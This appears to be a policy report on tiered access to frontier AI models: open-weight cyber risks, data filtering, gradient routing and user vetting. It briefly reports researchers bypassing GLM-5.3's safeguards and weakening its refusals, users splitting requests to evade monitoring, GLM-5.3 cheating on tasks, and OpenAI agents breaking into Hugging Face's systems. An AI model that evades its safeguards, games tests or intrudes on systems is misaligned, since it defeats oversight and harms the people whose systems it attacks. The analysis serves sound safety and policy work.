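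Both sides have a fair objection to letting the other decide. Nobody elected Amodei, and a military that depended on ten suppliers, each with its own forbidden uses, would find it hard to plan. But companies ordinarily have the right to refuse certain work, and the Pentagon could have bought elsewhere, as Amodei repeatedly offered to help it do. Congress could decide which uses of AI are lawful, rather than leaving the question to a company's policy or a secretary's memo.

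### What outsiders can check

When a supplier sets no limits, the main restraints are law and the military's own policy. The Fourth Amendment and surveillance statutes restrict spying on Americans. Pentagon Directive 3000.09, last revised in 2023, requires autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It also requires senior officials to review many such weapons before the armed forces develop or use them. The directive does not ban autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon can change it without a vote in Congress. The laws of war also apply to attacks planned with AI, but no treaty specifies which armed forces may use which models.

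The directive and the statutes are public, but few people can see whether the Pentagon follows them, because the prompts, the results and most of the contracts are secret. Courts offer limited help. In 2013 the Supreme Court threw out a challenge to a surveillance programme because the plaintiffs could not show that the government was likely to intercept their messages, which is hard to prove when the programme is secret. Congressional committees and the department's inspector general can examine classified work, though they may not publish what they find.

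Supplier limits are no easier to verify. If an officer used Claude Gov to track Americans in bulk, Anthropic would probably learn of it only from the Pentagon, a contractor or a leak. Much of what is publicly known about Claude Gov's safeguards comes from the lawsuits, and the public learned of Claude's part in the Maduro operation from the press. The Vanguard USA mentions a Senate bill on incident reporting by the Pentagon's large AI suppliers. Such reports would help only if the suppliers could see the incidents, and Anthropic could not see them on a classified network.

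## AI models with downloadable weights

A company that publishes a model's weights doesn't know who has copies or how they use them. When Anthropic put a copy of Claude on a classified network, it could no longer see how the Pentagon used the model, but it still knew who had the copy. The best open-weight models come from Chinese companies, and on most tests they are less than a year behind the best closed models.

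### What a company gives up when it publishes weights

The tiers at Anthropic and OpenAI depend on servers that the companies control. Once a model's weights are public, its developer has no account to check, no log to read and no way to ban an attacker, repair a safeguard or recall the model. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* therefore calls the risk of misuse persistent and irreversible when a model has dangerous abilities. (AISI is the UK's AI Security Institute.)

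Refusal training stays with the weights but gives little protection. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) tested a model that the Chinese company Z.ai announced in August. Simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that the researchers also weakened the model's refusals while preserving most of its ordinary skills.

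Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but other testers have had similar results. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 refused none of the tasks in 13 attack scenarios set by the security company Irregular. British and American government testers found that the safeguards of Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, did not stop it from attempting exploits.

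People can also weaken a model's refusals by accident. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites research in which well-meaning users damaged a model's safety training through small, seemingly harmless changes, and standard tests often missed the damage.

A licence can still forbid some uses of a model after its weights are published, but the developer has little means of enforcing it. Meta's licence for its open models prohibited military use, but Özcan and colleagues point to allegations that the models were used for Chinese military purposes. Export law has not filled this gap, since the AI Diffusion Rule's control on weights covered only closed models.

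The size of the largest models is a more practical obstacle. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, according to The Decoder's *Kimi's open model K3 nears GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5*. Even stored at half a byte each, they would take up 1,400 gigabytes, about the memory of ten Nvidia H200 chips. Few hobbyists own that much hardware, so most would use the model through a hosting company, which could choose to check accounts and keep logs. But a well-funded criminal group could rent the chips and run the model itself. Models small enough for a consumer graphics card also catch up with the best AI systems within a year, according to an August 2025 analysis listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

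### How far behind the open models are

Testers measure the gap in different ways. AISI tests models on 70 short hacking tasks and on longer attacks against simulated company networks. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks into indexes, including one for cybersecurity. Lyptus Research rates hacking tasks by how long they would take a human expert, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. *How far behind are open models?* compares benchmarks that have public questions with those that have private ones.

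| Source | What it measured | How far the best open models were behind |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, tests of models from January to September 2025 | Hacking | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, mid-2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Lyptus Research, 2026 | Hacking | 5.7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
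| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |

These figures don't show a clear trend, because AISI's gap narrowed while Epoch AI's general one widened slightly. The public benchmarks probably make open models look better than they are, since developers can train on the published questions or similar ones. Irregular found a related problem when it tested GLM-5.3's ability to find flaws that researchers had planted in open-source code. Memorised code contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined, and the model repeatedly reproduced such code even when told not to. Closed models also draw on memorised code in such tests.

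The gap also varies by subject. Moonshot's Kimi K3, announced on 16 July 2026, scored 57 on a general index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, against 60 for Claude Fable 5 and 59 for GPT-5.6 Sol. According to The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code*, it beat both at designing the visible parts of websites. But it scored about 39% on the hardest level of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, where some closed models score close to 90%.

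It was also far behind on hacking. UK AISI and CAISI (2026) jointly tested it on ExploitBench, which measures whether models can build exploits for 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. They also tested it on "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The US average on ExploitBench in the table comes from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

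| | GLM-5.2 (open) | Kimi K3 (open) | Leading US models (closed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24.4% | 32.2% | 76.2% |
| Flaws exploited to run any code the attacker chose | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
| Average progress through the network attack | Step 11 | Step 17 | Step 28.5 |

Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack once in ten attempts, while the two best closed models completed it six and seven times. The simulated network had no defenders, and setting off an alarm carried no penalty.

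Ordinary customers can't get the results in the last column, because the testers switched off the American models' system-level safeguards. An attacker who can't get past the safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol may do better with Kimi K3, even though it is the weaker model.

### How long a restricted tier lasts

GLM-5.3 narrowed the gap soon afterwards. According to Kumari, it built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, compared with 56 for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had restricted access to Mythos Preview in April, and by September anyone could download a model almost as good at this task. The restriction had therefore kept that level of skill scarce for about five months.

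The tier was still useful in September because Anthropic was by then using it for newer and stronger models. A restricted tier can last for years if the company keeps moving its threshold, much as NOAA keeps its strictest satellite conditions for images that nobody else sells. But each level of skill stays in the tier for only a few months. Lyptus Research found that the length of hacking tasks AI models can complete has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. It estimates that open models lag closed ones by the same 5.7 months, so the best open model should be able to handle tasks about half as long as the best closed one can.

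Defenders have to use those months to get fixes installed as well as to find flaws. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported an experiment with Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. GLM-5.3 turned fixes from six releases into working exploits, at roughly $1,000 each. Publishing a fix for open-source software reveals the flaw, and a capable model reduces the time an attacker needs to exploit it. The head start therefore helps an organisation less if it installs updates late.

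Open models are also cheap to run. AISI puts the cost of one long simulated attack at about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open model. V4-Pro did not get as far as the others, but at that price an attacker can afford many attempts.

Criminals have begun using open models in cyberattacks. On 24 November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise since September in attacks by people using AI agents. CyberScoop's account of the warning describes attackers who paired automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to AI models. The agency did not consider the attacks novel, but said that AI had made them faster, cheaper and more persistent, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of those it had seen. The rise began around the time GLM-5.3's weights became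 available, but open models can't explain all of it, because some of the attackers used resold accounts.

### Filtering dangerous subjects out of the training data

Safeguards on an open model are easy to remove, so a developer could instead try to release weights that lack the dangerous ability. One approach is unlearning, which is meant to delete knowledge from a finished model. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) summarises research showing that abilities are hard to define and hard to remove without side effects, and that many unlearning methods hide knowledge without erasing it.

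Data filtering removes documents on a dangerous subject before training begins. The most thorough public test is *Deep Ignorance*, which Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues published in August 2025. They trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on a full collection of text and others on filtered versions of it. They used a list of keywords to flag documents that might help someone make a biological weapon. For one version of the filter, they then used a classifier to choose which flagged documents to remove. A stricter version removed every flagged document, which was still less than a tenth of the total.

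The filtered models did little better than guessing on test questions about dangerous biology, and the researchers saw no loss of ability in unrelated subjects. They then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the models on up to 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of text about biological threats. The filtered models substantially resisted this for up to 10,000 training steps, whereas safeguards that developers add after training had mostly failed within a few dozen.

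This is the strongest evidence that a safeguard can survive the release of a model's weights, but it has limits. The retraining text was equivalent to about 2,000 books, which is a lot for an amateur to collect but only about 0.05% of the models' original training text. The test questions measured knowledge related to biological weapons, not the ability to make one. A filtered model could still use dangerous information if someone put it in the prompt, so a model that can search the web may find what its developer left out.

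Model size is another uncertainty, since Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many parameters as the models in *Deep Ignorance*. A larger model may be able to work out missing facts from the science that remains in its training data. Claude Mythos 5 adds to this concern because it is skilled at predicting changes to virus shells, although Anthropic had not trained it to do this.

### Confining a subject to a removable part

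Filtering also depends on finding the right documents, and a few that slip through can teach the model what the developer wanted to leave out. Gradient routing, which Alex Cloud, Jacob Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues introduced in 2024, is meant to tolerate such mistakes. In ordinary training, each passage of text slightly adjusts weights throughout the model, and the gradient is the calculation that determines the direction and size of each adjustment. Gradient routing changes where the adjustments go:

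1. The developer labels passages about the subject to be removed, such as virology.
2. When the model trains on a labelled passage, the adjustments go mainly or only to a reserved block of weights.
3. After training, the developer deletes the block.

In one experiment, the researchers labelled only a short list of virology words. Deleting the block made the model worse at predicting virology text in general, including words they had not labelled. This is probably because once the block holds part of a subject, the model uses it for related text too, so the block comes to store more of the subject.

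Selective gradient masking is a stricter version of gradient routing, in which labelled passages can adjust only the reserved block. Igor Shilov, Cloud and colleagues tested it in *Beyond Data Filtering*, published in December 2025. They removed one of two languages from a small model, then removed biology from a model trained on English Wikipedia. When some of the labels were wrong, the method removed more of the unwanted subject for the same loss of other knowledge than either filtering or the earlier form of gradient routing did. Restoring the biology took seven times as many retraining steps as after a common unlearning method.

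This could be useful for tiered access because one expensive training run could produce two different models. A company could keep the complete model on its servers for verified biologists and publish the weights without the block. Anthropic can't do this with Fable and Mythos, because publishing Fable's weights would give away Mythos's skills too. Wybitul suggests a version for closed models, in which the company's system detects when the model uses its virology module and stops the answer unless the user has permission. He calls the idea entirely theoretical.

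The evidence for selective gradient masking comes from much smaller models than the evidence for filtering. The Wikipedia model had 254 million parameters, and Kimi K3 has about 11,000 times as many. The researchers measured how well the Wikipedia model predicted biology text but did not test whether it could help with dangerous laboratory work. Deleting a block also doesn't stop a model from using information that a user supplies in the prompt.

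### Why biology is easier to remove than hacking

Both methods work only on a subject that the developer can separate from the rest of what the model learns. Much of dangerous biology consists of specific facts and laboratory techniques found largely in specialist papers. A model that has never read about how viruses evade the immune system can still draft contracts or write software. Vaccine researchers would lose a useful tool, but they are a small group, and a company could serve them through a verified tier.

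Hacking is much closer to ordinary programming. To find a flaw, a model has to understand what code does and notice where that differs from what its author intended, as a programmer does when fixing a bug. In Irregular's scenarios, GLM-5.3 wrote and repaired scripts, connected machines to one another and recovered from failed attempts, all skills that a company's IT department would want in an assistant.

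A developer could still filter descriptions of known exploits out of the training data. That might make a model less useful to a beginner, but a strong programming model could probably work out many of the techniques. OpenAI's more permissive GPT-5.5-Cyber was not much better at hacking than the ordinary GPT-5.5, so much of the skill was already in the general model. Removing that skill might mean publishing a worse programming model, and few companies would accept that unless their competitors did too. For cybersecurity, developers of open models can therefore do more by choosing when and to whom they release the weights than by filtering.

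### Releasing weights in stages

Özcan and colleagues propose that developers open models only as far as they can show that doing so is safe. Government institutes would set risk thresholds and publish methods for testing against them. Most models would stay open to everyone. If a model exceeded a threshold but had clear scientific value, credentialed researchers could download it through a verified-access programme, like the one for UK Biobank's genetic and medical data. Other researchers could experiment with the model in a sandbox, a controlled environment that doesn't give them a copy of its weights. Özcan and colleagues accept that some future models may be too dangerous for any open tier.

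The download tier is the weakest part of this plan, as the LLaMA leak showed. Each approved researcher holds a complete copy of the weights, so one careless researcher is enough for them to leak. A sandbox avoids this, but only by keeping the weights on someone's server, as closed companies do with their tiers.

Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai first gave the model only to selected security partners, in controlled environments. Abdullahi's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that Z.ai also held back the weights while it completed safety work. It published them a few weeks after the partners got access, which gave everyone the same access. By the end of September, Anthropic had found the safeguards easy to bypass.

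A delay could also give outsiders time to test a model before an irreversible release. Moonshot planned to publish Kimi K3's weights by 27 July, and the British and American institutes issued their assessment on 23 July. But the institutes had no power to stop the release. TechInformed reports that Moonshot later published the weights under a custom licence.

Any such scheme also needs most of the leading developers to take part. Özcan and colleagues give the example of Anthropic's warning in 2025 that its closed model Opus 4 might help people make weapons of mass destruction. DeepSeek's open R1 model scored higher on general benchmarks, though those benchmarks did not measure this danger. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models recommends safety measures before release for both open and closed models, but it is voluntary, and US officials planned to exempt open models from their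 own testing programme.

### Benefits, and the argument about added risk

AISI notes that users can run an open model privately, adapt it to a particular task and rely on it without fear that the supplier will change or withdraw it. A hospital can use one to process patient records without sending them to an AI company. When Anthropic switched off Fable and Mythos in June, people who had downloaded open models could still use their copies. Some safety research, including some of AISI's, also requires access to the weights.

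Defenders use open models too. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can then stop millions. Papadatos, a critic of open release quoted in the same article, thinks this is overstated because a ransomware gang, unlike a hospital, can change its tactics in a week.

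Supporters of open models also argue that regulators should count only marginal risk, meaning the risk a release adds beyond that of existing tools. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues made this case in 2024 and found that most studies of the dangers of open models had not made this comparison. Without it, a regulator could ban a model for providing information already available in library books. That year, a US Commerce Department agency concluded that there was too little evidence to justify restricting open weights and recommended that the government monitor the risks.

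The principle is reasonable, but the answer depends on the baseline. Comparing an open model with an equally skilled closed one can understate the added risk, because the closed model's safeguards make it less useful to an attacker. Most of the added risk comes from the first open model to reach a new level of skill. Now that GLM-5.3 is available, for example, another open model that is equally good at hacking adds little risk. But if each new model is only slightly better than the last, every release can pass a test of added risk while the total danger keeps growing.

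In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) tests the argument against events. In early October he had written that even releasing Mythos's weights in April would have been more or less fine. GLM-5.3 had reached a similar level, and more than a month after Z.ai released its weights there was little public evidence of serious new harm. He expected open models to speed up existing trends in cyberattacks without causing a sudden jump in risk. Later that month, researchers disclosed so many critical software flaws that some people called it "Black October".

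Lambert largely stands by his view but is nervous about it, and he no longer thinks "fine" is the right word for the expensive changes software companies face. He points out that an exploit is only one step in an attack. The Firefox exploits in Epoch AI's experiment, for example, work only if the victim visits a website the attacker has prepared. The National Cyber Security Centre has reported familiar attacks at greater speed and lower cost, which fits his prediction so far. But its report covers less than three months in which attackers could have used GLM-5.3, and the next open models will be more capable.

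## Proposals for tiered access to AI and the objections to them

Most proposals for tiered access assume that a model's weights stay on a company's servers. Researchers worked out the main ideas before Anthropic and OpenAI set up their programmes in 2026. The proposals differ mainly in what an applicant must prove.

### Lending the tool and keeping the weights

Shevlane (2022), in *Structured access*, described how a developer could let people use a model without giving them a copy. He compared this arrangement to a keycard that opens only certain rooms in a building.

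He argues that because a file of weights is both information and a tool, someone who shares the information can't choose which uses follow. Microsoft researchers ran into this problem with DialoGPT, a chatbot whose answers were often offensive. They published the model but left out the last piece of code needed to produce text. Users couldn't generate any text without that code, but those who found a replacement online could use the model without restriction. A developer who hosts a model instead of releasing it can allow one use, block another and change the rules later.

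Structured access needs two kinds of control. Use controls govern who may use the model and for what. For example, a company that doesn't want its model to diagnose patients could turn away customers who plan to use it that way. Unlike removing medical text from the training data, this leaves the model's medical knowledge intact for everyone else. Modification and reproduction controls stop people from escaping the use controls by retraining the model or building a copy.

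Shevlane's main early example was GPT-3, for which OpenAI itself decided what uses to permit. It generally allowed some, such as extracting keywords, banned others, such as spam, and judged sensitive ones, such as writing social media posts, case by case. Outside developers needed approval for their applications, and OpenAI could monitor whether they kept their promises. Shevlane did not set a standard of proof for users. He suggested that governments could set the rules instead of the developer, or that a shared hosting organisation could employ experts to decide for many developers.

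### Giving defenders an advantage

Differential access, a 2025 scheme, applies similar controls to AI that can hack. It is meant to help defenders as well as keep attackers out. Its designers worried that if only a few governments and companies could use the strongest models, everyone else would be unprepared when a hostile state built or stole one.

The developer first rates the model's skills, for example on a scale from the UK's AI Security Institute. Level 1 matches a technical person with little security knowledge, level 4 an expert, and level 6 a well-resourced state. A model that scores 2 in one area and 5 in another counts as a 5. The developer then uses the rating to help choose between three approaches.

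| Approach | Risk from the model | Who gets access | What they must show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promote Access | Lower | Potentially anyone, with extra help for chosen defenders | Little or nothing |
| Manage Access | Medium | Vetted organisations and researchers, in tiers | Identity, good security and often the planned use |
| Deny by Default | Highest, such as giving a small criminal group the abilities of a state | A few defenders | That they meet strict criteria, under continuous monitoring |

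The developer normally decides who gets access, but a third party could do so if it has more expertise or if the applicant competes with the developer. Whoever decides looks at the applicant's "maturity" (how well it protects itself and whether its staff can use the model) and its "criticality" (how much other people depend on it). Makers of operating systems, for example, score highly on both.

A power company may be critical but have weak security. The scheme gives such companies priority, but it also recommends admitting only organisations that meet basic security standards. Its proposed solution is to help these companies largely through the suppliers that sell them security products.

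The operator of a model in the most dangerous category could keep it private and use it to simulate attacks on defenders' networks at their request. Defenders would learn their weak points without getting access to the model. But they would have to let the operator into sensitive systems, and if the operator were an intelligence agency, they might worry that it would exploit the flaws it found.

### Matching credentials to subjects

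Wybitul proposes dividing access by subject. He gives the example of someone who asks which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise. As with requests to break into a network, the wording of the question doesn't show whether the person has a good purpose. Under his plan, a developer and outside experts would sort such knowledge into categories and choose the credential required for each.

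In his illustration, anyone could get answers about basic biology. Protocols for CRISPR, a method of editing genes, would require an identity check, and answers about viral surface proteins would require a biosafety certificate. When an answer fell into a restricted category, the system would check whether the user had the right credential. If not, it could refuse and name the credential needed. In uncertain cases, it could answer but keep more detailed records.

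Wybitul puts the cost of commercial identity verification at under $2 per user, paid once. He also estimates that requiring verification for every question related to pathogens would affect only 0.85% of queries. For comparison, he cites a figure of about 0.5% for harmless queries that one existing set of classifiers wrongly refuses.

The plan is easiest to defend where a model already refuses to answer, because users can either prove who they are or accept the refusal, as they do now. Adding a check to questions the model now answers freely makes some honest users worse off. As with Fable 5's fallbacks, the burden is also low on average but much heavier for biologists.

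### Google DeepMind's use-case review

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025) describes how Google DeepMind might restrict access to models with dangerous abilities. The company would first write a policy on which uses justify access. It could then require applicants to submit a statement of intended use, much as university scientists submit risky experiments to a review board.

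Reviewers would also vet the applicant, who would need a clean record as well as an acceptable purpose. They could ask for a government identity document, search news reports and lists of known terrorists, and look through the applicant's past queries.

After approval, the company would keep checking that the customer's queries matched the stated purpose. Shah and colleagues borrow several warning signs from banks, such as connections from sanctioned countries, a sudden jump in activity or a change of account owner. Customers who wanted to fine-tune the model might first have to submit their training data for inspection.

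An AI company could give approved users a separate, less restricted model, or it could offer everyone the same model and check permissions only when someone tried to use a dangerous ability. The second arrangement spares most customers any vetting, but it depends on the system detecting those attempts.

### Small defenders and allied governments

Judging applicants by their security and expertise favours large companies. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it chose 12 American technology companies as its inner circle and gave access to another 40 organisations, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*. Schools and water utilities are also targets for hackers, but they may have nobody who could complete an application or use the model.

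The best reply is that large suppliers protect their customers too. If Microsoft fixes a flaw in Windows, a school with no security staff benefits once it installs the update. Suppliers' fixes help much less with software that a utility commissioned for itself, or with a badly configured server.

OpenAI criticised the focus on large companies and in April opened its programme to vetted federal, state and local governments. Sasha Baker, its head of national security policy, said defensive tools should not be only for "the Fortune 50", Gold reports in *OpenAI wants to put its most powerful model at all levels*. Small towns may still lack the staff to use the programme, but opening it to local governments removes one obstacle.

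Rich allied countries were excluded too. In April POLITICO spoke to officials from eight national cybersecurity agencies in Europe. According to The Decoder, only Germany's agency confirmed talks with Anthropic about Mythos, and it had not been able to test the model. Britain's AI Security Institute had already tested it and published the results.

By May, governments were negotiating for access to AI models. Semafor's *Japan, EU seek out AI models for cyber defense* reported that Anthropic had denied EU regulators access, while OpenAI had offered the EU its latest model. Three large Japanese banks were due to get Mythos after the US Treasury Secretary met Japan's prime minister. According to Rzeczpospolita's *UE walczy o Mythosa. Amerykanie odcięli Europę od cybertarczy AI*, Israel's cyber directorate wanted Mythos to protect government networks from hackers backed by Iran, and Spain's economy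 minister said that European talks had made limited progress. Stéphanie Yon-Courtin, a French member of the European Parliament, argued that Europe could not call itself autonomous if Washington decided which models it could use. Rzeczpospolita attributes Europe's exclusion largely to the White House, while Semafor attributes it to Anthropic, so it is unclear who made the final decision.

The June export order sharpened the division. Constantin (2026), in *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order*, reports that the American companies Cisco and Dragos kept their access to the preview version, while the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, lost it.

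In July the European Commission published a plan on AI and cybersecurity. In it, the Commission acknowledged that companies outside the EU develop most of the strongest models and that opaque processes often determine who can get them, according to Sevenard and Cook's *Mythos and the Coming End of European Digital Sovereignty* (2026). ENISA was testing Mythos 5 by 10 September (AFP, *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access*, 2026), five months after Anthropic announced the preview.

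Anthropic had a reasonable case for starting with a small group, since every new member increases the chance of a leak. But that risk doesn't justify making an allied government's cyber agency wait longer than a private company. Louise Marie Hurel, a researcher at the British defence think tank RUSI, warns in *Gatekeeping the Frontier* that excluding countries pushes them towards open-weight models, many of them Chinese. Singapore's national AI programme already builds on Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba.

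Access by credential can also exclude people in poorer countries, such as a biologist whose country issues no recognised biosafety certificate. Wybitul suggests that developers work with regional authorities and review such cases by hand in the meantime. This would help only if developers employed enough reviewers with local knowledge.

### A company's terms and a regulator's licence

Hurel asks who sets the tiers, by what published criteria, and what someone can do if they are denied access. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio told POLITICO he was deeply concerned that companies, rather than regulators, were making these decisions.

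Shevlane replies that a company can enforce rules that someone else writes. A shopkeeper checks a customer's age before selling alcohol, but the law sets the age. Similarly, a government could decide who may use a dangerous ability and leave the checking to developers. No US law yet does this for AI, so American companies still write most of the rules they enforce.

Under the Gun Control Act, by contrast, ATF must give a dealer written notice of the specific grounds for refusing or revoking a licence. The dealer must receive notice of a revocation before it takes effect. The dealer can ask ATF for a hearing and then take the case to a federal court, which considers it afresh.

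Applicants rejected by Anthropic for its cybersecurity programme can apply again, but reapplying doesn't give them an independent review. *Beyond Training* (2026) calls private arrangements of this kind "licensing". Its definition includes documented terms, thresholds for moving between tiers and procedures for revoking access, but no right of appeal.

There is little data on how these private decisions turn out. Anthropic and OpenAI have said roughly how many organisations or people they admit, but neither appears to publish how many applicants it rejects, how long applicants wait or how often a second application succeeds. Without those figures, outsiders can't tell whether small companies or foreign researchers fail to get access more often than other applicants.

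Government vetting can be slow and opaque too. The fastest 90% of initial Top Secret clearances took an average of 206 days in early 2025, against a goal of 114, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Security Clearances Don’t Determine Whom a President Can Trust*. Anthropic's target for its lowest verified tier is two days, though a clearance involves a much deeper investigation.

Government schemes do not always offer a hearing either. In January 2026 the US Air Force ended hearings for people appealing against being refused access to its most closely guarded programmes, though officials still review the documents. A lawyer quoted in Dayton Daily News' *Air Force ends in-person hearings for 'Special Access Program' appeals* said that people who lose access sometimes have to guess why.

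The US executive order of June 2026 has a similar problem, because it uses classified tests to decide which models the government may preview. Hurel contrasts this with the EU's AI Act, which states publicly when the AI Office can demand information about a model or evaluate it. She wants companies and governments to agree first on basic disclosure, including what triggers a review and what a "trusted partner" must prove. That would require few resources and could come before any formal licensing system.

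### Borrowed and stolen identities

An identity check establishes who someone is, but not what they intend to do. A qualified virologist can have bad motives, and even an honest one can lend her account to somebody else. A far more thorough check than any $2 service offers can fail to prevent this. In October 2026 an American defence contractor pleaded guilty to helping a scheme that places North Koreans in remote jobs. Kapko (2026), in *Defense contractor pleads guilty to aiding North Korean remote worker scheme*, reports that he let others use his identity and top secret clearance to apply for almost 100 jobs, with limited success.

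*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) lists stolen login details and access that lasts too long among the main risks of letting outside experts test models. It recommends giving each person only the access a task requires, and only for a limited time. If an account expires when a contract ends, a thief has less time to use it.

Supporters of vetting also argue that it can work even if it doesn't reveal a user's intent. Wybitul expects basic identity checks to help mainly by deterring misuse and leaving a trail for investigators. Such checks work best against people who fear arrest, and less well against a foreign intelligence service or someone using a stolen passport.

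Monitoring users after approval covers part of the remaining gap, but criminals may learn to imitate normal behaviour, as bank customers once split large transfers to stay below the $10,000 reporting threshold. US law made this a crime, and Shah and colleagues suggest that AI companies similarly penalise attempts to evade their monitoring. A user can also divide a harmful project into requests that each look harmless, which is one reason Wybitul would by default refuse ambiguous requests from unverified users.

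### Power for those who hold the full model

Howard (2023), in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, made a broader argument against restricting access, in response to a proposal to license the development of the most advanced models. He reasoned that nobody can make a general-purpose model safe for every use, so regulators would end up allowing the public only a restricted service. The few people with the full model would then have a large advantage over everyone else, which they could use to build even better models. Rich organisations could train their own, at a cost he put at about $100 million, and ruthless ones could steal a copy.

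Howard would regulate harmful applications and make the people responsible for them liable. He would also require anyone who connects an AI system to sensitive infrastructure to disclose the connection. This approach works best when the user is a company that a court can punish, and it offers less protection against an anonymous attacker in another country.

Shevlane had answered a version of Howard's argument a year earlier. He argued that publishing a model lets each person use it but gives nobody a say in how others use it. He also argued that wide availability doesn't necessarily spread power. If shops sold handcuffs to everyone, the police would still be the ones who could lawfully make arrests, and an employee can't install surveillance software on his boss's computer just because it exists.

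The handcuffs comparison fits tools that depend on legal authority or control of a workplace. It fits hacking less well, because a small group with a capable model can attack a much larger organisation. Wider access to such a model might therefore spread power, including to criminals.

Open-weight models have so far limited the advantage that Howard feared, because outsiders have full access to them and they are only months behind the best closed models. But customer tiers do not restrict what a developer does with its own model. Shah and colleagues would limit how many employees can reach the weights and monitor how they use that access. Those measures protect against theft by an insider, but preventing a company's leaders from using the full model to gain an advantage over customers or competitors would require outside oversight.

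### Checks, logs and privacy

Verification links a person's real name to the questions they ask. Wybitul acknowledges that this creates risks of surveillance and leaks. A researcher's queries could reveal an unpublished discovery, and a penetration tester's could show how to break into her client's network. Thieves would therefore have reason to steal the logs that a company uses to catch them.

Some monitoring needs only the number and timing of requests, or login locations. But checking whether someone is using a model for its approved purpose often means reading the requests. Wybitul suggests using systems such as Anthropic's Clio, which is designed to analyse usage while preserving privacy.

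Encryption may eventually let a company search for signs of misuse in data that it can't read, but Shah and colleagues consider such methods still too inefficient for large language models. Secure enclaves, which isolate data in a protected part of a processor, are closer to practical use.

Competition could also weaken monitoring, because customers with confidential data may prefer the supplier that keeps the fewest records. Anthropic has already relaxed its record-keeping rule for some Fable 5 customers.
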